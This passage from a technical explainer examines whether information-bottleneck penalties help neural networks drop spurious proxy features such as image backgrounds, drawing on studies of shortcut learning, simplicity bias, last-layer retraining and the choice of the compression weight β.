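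Averaging also limits how much a recovered cue can help. Suppose in the original two-cue example, the mainline code holds the background and the supplemental code holds the shape. The background is right 95% of the time, so its log-odds are 2.94, compared with 2.20 for the shape. The average therefore agrees with the background whenever the two cues disagree, and accuracy in the new environment stays at 50%. The recovered shape still makes the model less overconfident, lowering the log loss there from 2.20 bits to 0.86.

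### Separating features from noise with an adversary

Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* that the VIB's KL penalty puts the same pressure on every dimension of the code, so it does not separate weak useful features from noise. Tightening the bottleneck to remove the noise therefore discards those features too, and loosening it to keep them also keeps the noise.

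Their method, AdverISF, uses two encoders and an adversary:

1. A feature encoder produces a code with the usual VIB loss.
2. A noise encoder receives the input and the feature code. It has almost no compression penalty, and its code must help predict the label. Without that requirement, it could output random numbers.
3. A discriminator receives pairs of feature and noise codes. Some pairs come from the same example, and others are shuffled. The encoders learn to make the two kinds indistinguishable, which they are only if the codes are statistically independent.
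4. A second block takes the noise code as its input and extracts another feature code from it. The final predictor uses the feature codes from both blocks.

The fourth step is meant to recover weak features that the first block rejected. But Ning and colleagues say that the noise code contains both subtle useful features and spurious correlations. The second block keeps whatever helps predict the training labels, and this criterion doesn't separate the useful features from the spurious correlations.

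In the two-cue example, the first feature code would hold the background. The noise code can hold whether shape and background agree, since they do so 86% of the time on both grass and sand, but it can't hold the shape itself, which is correlated with the background. Combined with the background, the agreement bit reveals the shape. If the second block passes that bit on, the predictor has both cues in full and, like the uncompressed model, is right only 50% of the time in the new environment.

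The next table gives the better result from AdverISF's two training schedules. In the concrete and cement tasks, the model predicts a material's strength from its recipe, and scores are in R².

| Task | Examples | No bottleneck | VIB | InfoR-LSF | AdverISF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 30 | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.269 | 0.526 |
| Concrete | 500 | 0.886 | 0.877 | 0.882 | 0.829 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 23.3% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 28.0% |
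| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 45.1% | 48.4% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| Cement | 60 | −1.559 | 0.617 | 0.795 | 0.897 |

AdverISF did best when data were very scarce, but its advantage disappeared as data became more plentiful. The cement test is the most realistic because its test recipes came from a later batch of experiments, but there were only nine recipes. On that task, InfoR-LSF had a higher validation score than AdverISF (0.830 compared with 0.808), so a developer choosing by validation score would have picked InfoR-LSF.

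None of this shows that the extra features were intended cues. Ning and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to less overfitting on background textures, but they report no test with changed backgrounds. Their artificial dataset has strong features, weak features and noise, but no proxy. When trained on 20% of this data, the VIB scored 0.147 and an ordinary network scored 0.230. This supports the claim that compression loses weak signals. InfoR-LSF also scored 0.147, so its supplemental code did not recover them.

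The weak features needed a much lower penalty than the strong ones. On the artificial data, a penalty weight of about 0.01 worked best for the first feature code. For the second, a weight of 0.1 made R² negative in every configuration, and stable results required a weight of 0.001 or less.

### Networks learn easy cues first

Both methods assume the network can extract the intended cue from the start, but it has often learned only the proxy by the time the penalty takes effect.

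Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They built inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden features, an intended cue that was right 90% of the time and a proxy, and made the proxy more available by amplifying it. With enough amplification, networks relied mainly on the proxy even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in purely linear ones.

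Similarly, an image network shown a circle and a square whose colors indicated the class favored the larger object even when it was the less reliable indicator. On Waterbirds, networks were more sensitive to the background than its predictive value justified, and shrinking the background or removing its color helped them recognize birds in unusual surroundings.

An exact bottleneck is unaffected by how available a feature is, because amplifying a feature does not change its mutual information with anything. Compression could therefore help when the background is more available than the shape. If the shape is right 90% of the time and the background 85%, an ordinary network may still rely on the background, but the best deterministic code keeps only the shape for β between about 0.26 and 0.45. This insensitivity to scale may also be why compression solved the cow-and-camel unit test of Ahuja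 and colleagues, where the intended cue had much smaller values than the background. But the penalty can favor the shape only if the network learns to extract it.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied how a proxy delays this learning. Their inputs are rows of +1s and −1s. The intended cue is a function of one group of entries and always equals the label. The proxy is a function of another group and matches the label in most examples. For example, the proxy could be the product of 4 entries and the intended cue the product of 10, which makes the intended cue far harder to learn.

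Simpler proxies and stronger correlations both slowed the learning of the intended cue, and even a proxy almost as complex as the intended cue caused a delay. The reason is that a network learns from its errors, and a good proxy leaves few of them. Let ε be the share of training examples in which the proxy points to the wrong label. Once the network has learned the proxy, the gradient for the intended cue shrinks by a factor of

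4ε(1 − ε).

If the proxy is wrong in 5% of examples, the gradient is 19% of what it would be without the proxy, and if the proxy is wrong in 1%, the gradient is 4% of that value. With unlimited data, the networks still eventually learned the intended cue perfectly, even at 1%. With limited data, the delay in learning it left them less robust.

The theorem in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* describes how a network can come to rely entirely on a proxy. At first, the weights for the linear proxy and the XOR signal grow by similar percentages at each step, but the proxy gets a much larger head start. Once the proxy is strong, the network is confident about most examples, so their gradients almost vanish and the XOR weights nearly stop growing. If examples where the proxy and the XOR signal conflict are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero as the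 number of input dimensions grows, even with enough data to learn the XOR if there were no proxy.

When conflicting examples make up a fixed share ε of the data, simulations suggest that the network can eventually learn the XOR signal. For one idealized neuron, the signal overtakes the proxy after a time

log(√g / s) / (2ε(1 − ε)g), where g = log((1 − ε)/ε)

and s is the signal's starting strength. With s = 0.01, this time is 12.6 units if 10% of examples conflict and 59 if 1% do.

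### Features that networks keep but do not use

However, a network that relies on the proxy may still represent the intended cue. Several research groups have found that retraining only the last layer, on data in which the proxy no longer predicts the label, can restore much of the lost accuracy. Qiu and colleagues explain that the proxy and the intended cue tend to occupy separate groups of neurons, and that retraining works by reducing the weights on the proxy's group.

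Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured where in a network the intended cue gets lost. They trained pairs of image networks that shared their early layers. The shared layers learned from data with a planted proxy, but in each pair, one network's later layers learned from clean data. Any accuracy this network still lacked must have been lost in the shared layers.

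For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, training with a nearly perfect background proxy raised the error on clean test data from 2.1% to 18.2%. The last layer accounted for 67% of this increase, so replacing it with one trained on clean data would bring the error down to about 7.4%. Across three datasets and four kinds of network, the last layer's share was between 67% and 88%. All these networks had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, which probably helped, since they could already represent birds before being trained with the proxy.

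A bottleneck is likely to remove these unused features. A VIB placed just before the last layer penalizes the information stored there, including features that the classifier ignores and that therefore don't improve the training predictions. This is consistent with Xie and Li's transfer test, in which the VIB lost 2.6 points on SST-2, because that test also retrained only a linear classifier on frozen features. A developer who plans to repair a model by retraining its last layer may therefore be better off without the penalty.

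A model's features don't always retain the intended signal. Trinh and colleagues found little sign of the coin in the features of their CoinRun agent, whose training contained no conflicting examples.

### When to apply the penalty

In the data Qiu and colleagues used, the intended cue always equals the label, so an exact bottleneck would keep only that cue for every β between 0 and 1. But gradient descent has to reach that solution through stages in which the cue is only partly learned.

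Suppose the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and a half-trained shape detector does so 60% of the time, with independent errors. The detector alone provides 0.029 bits about the label. If the code already contains the background, the detector's output adds only 0.0055 bits about the label and takes another 0.98 bits to store. A deterministic code would drop that output for any β above 0.006. The classifier's errors would then no longer help train the detector, so it might never become accurate enough to make the background redundant.

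An early penalty also works in the opposite direction, because the noise it adds to the proxy leaves the network with more errors to learn from. If the noise reduced the background's reliability from 95% to 80%, the gradient for the shape would rise from 19% to 64% of its normal size. But in an exact bottleneck, that much noise requires a β of about 0.78, far above the level at which the code drops the half-trained detector.

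This is a reason to raise the penalty gradually, as Lu and colleagues did with agents. The network could first learn both cues, and the penalty could then remove the redundant one. Qiu and colleagues found that networks retain a strongly correlated proxy even after learning the intended cue, so the proxy would still be there for a late penalty to remove.

The schedule works only if the network learns the intended cue before the penalty begins. When conflicting examples are rare, this may take a long time, and the training loss barely shows whether it has happened because the proxy already keeps the loss low. When there are no conflicting examples, waiting doesn't help, since the factor 4ε(1 − ε) is zero. The late penalty would then compress a network that relies on the proxy and remove any remaining trace of the intended cue. None of these studies of training order used a compression penalty,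 so the predictions about timing are untested.

### Choosing β without out-of-distribution data

Choosing β by accuracy on held-out data from the training environment favors the proxy whenever the proxy predicts better there, as happened with the two groups of colored digits.

One alternative is to fix β at a very low value, as Xie and Li did. This reduces the loss of intended signals but also limits compression. No moderate value seems to suit every task. Ning and colleagues used weights from 0.0005 to 0.2 for the plain VIB, depending on the dataset.

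Qiu and colleagues point out that most methods for removing proxies instead rely on a validation set in which the proxy and the label are unrelated. A developer who has such data can use it to choose β, but could also use it to retrain the last layer. Qiu and colleagues found that the first few balanced examples bring the largest improvement. Choosing β well should therefore be compared with retraining the last layer on the same labelled examples, but none of the work described here does this.

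A developer without such data may be able to find conflicting examples by watching the network early in training. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that a strong proxy soon dominates the output of a two-layer network. Examples in which the proxy points to the wrong label then get visibly different outputs from the rest of their class. Their method, SPARE, groups each class by these early outputs and samples the small groups more often as training continues. It can work without a validation set labeled for the proxy.

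The same groups could serve as a rough validation set for β, although Yang and colleagues did not use them that way. They would be least reliable when the proxy is about as hard to learn as the intended cue. Qiu and colleagues found that the network then learns both cues at the same time, and early outputs no longer separate the examples well. For two existing methods of this kind, the overlap between the selected examples and the truly conflicting ones stayed below 50%.

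Using a separate classifier to decide when to stop raising β also requires pictures in which the cues conflict. The classifier is meant to check whether the intended cue, such as a cow's shape, can still be read from the code, but on ordinary training pictures it could succeed by reading the background. If the training data contain no pictures with conflicting cues, someone has to supply them, for instance by photographing cows on sand.
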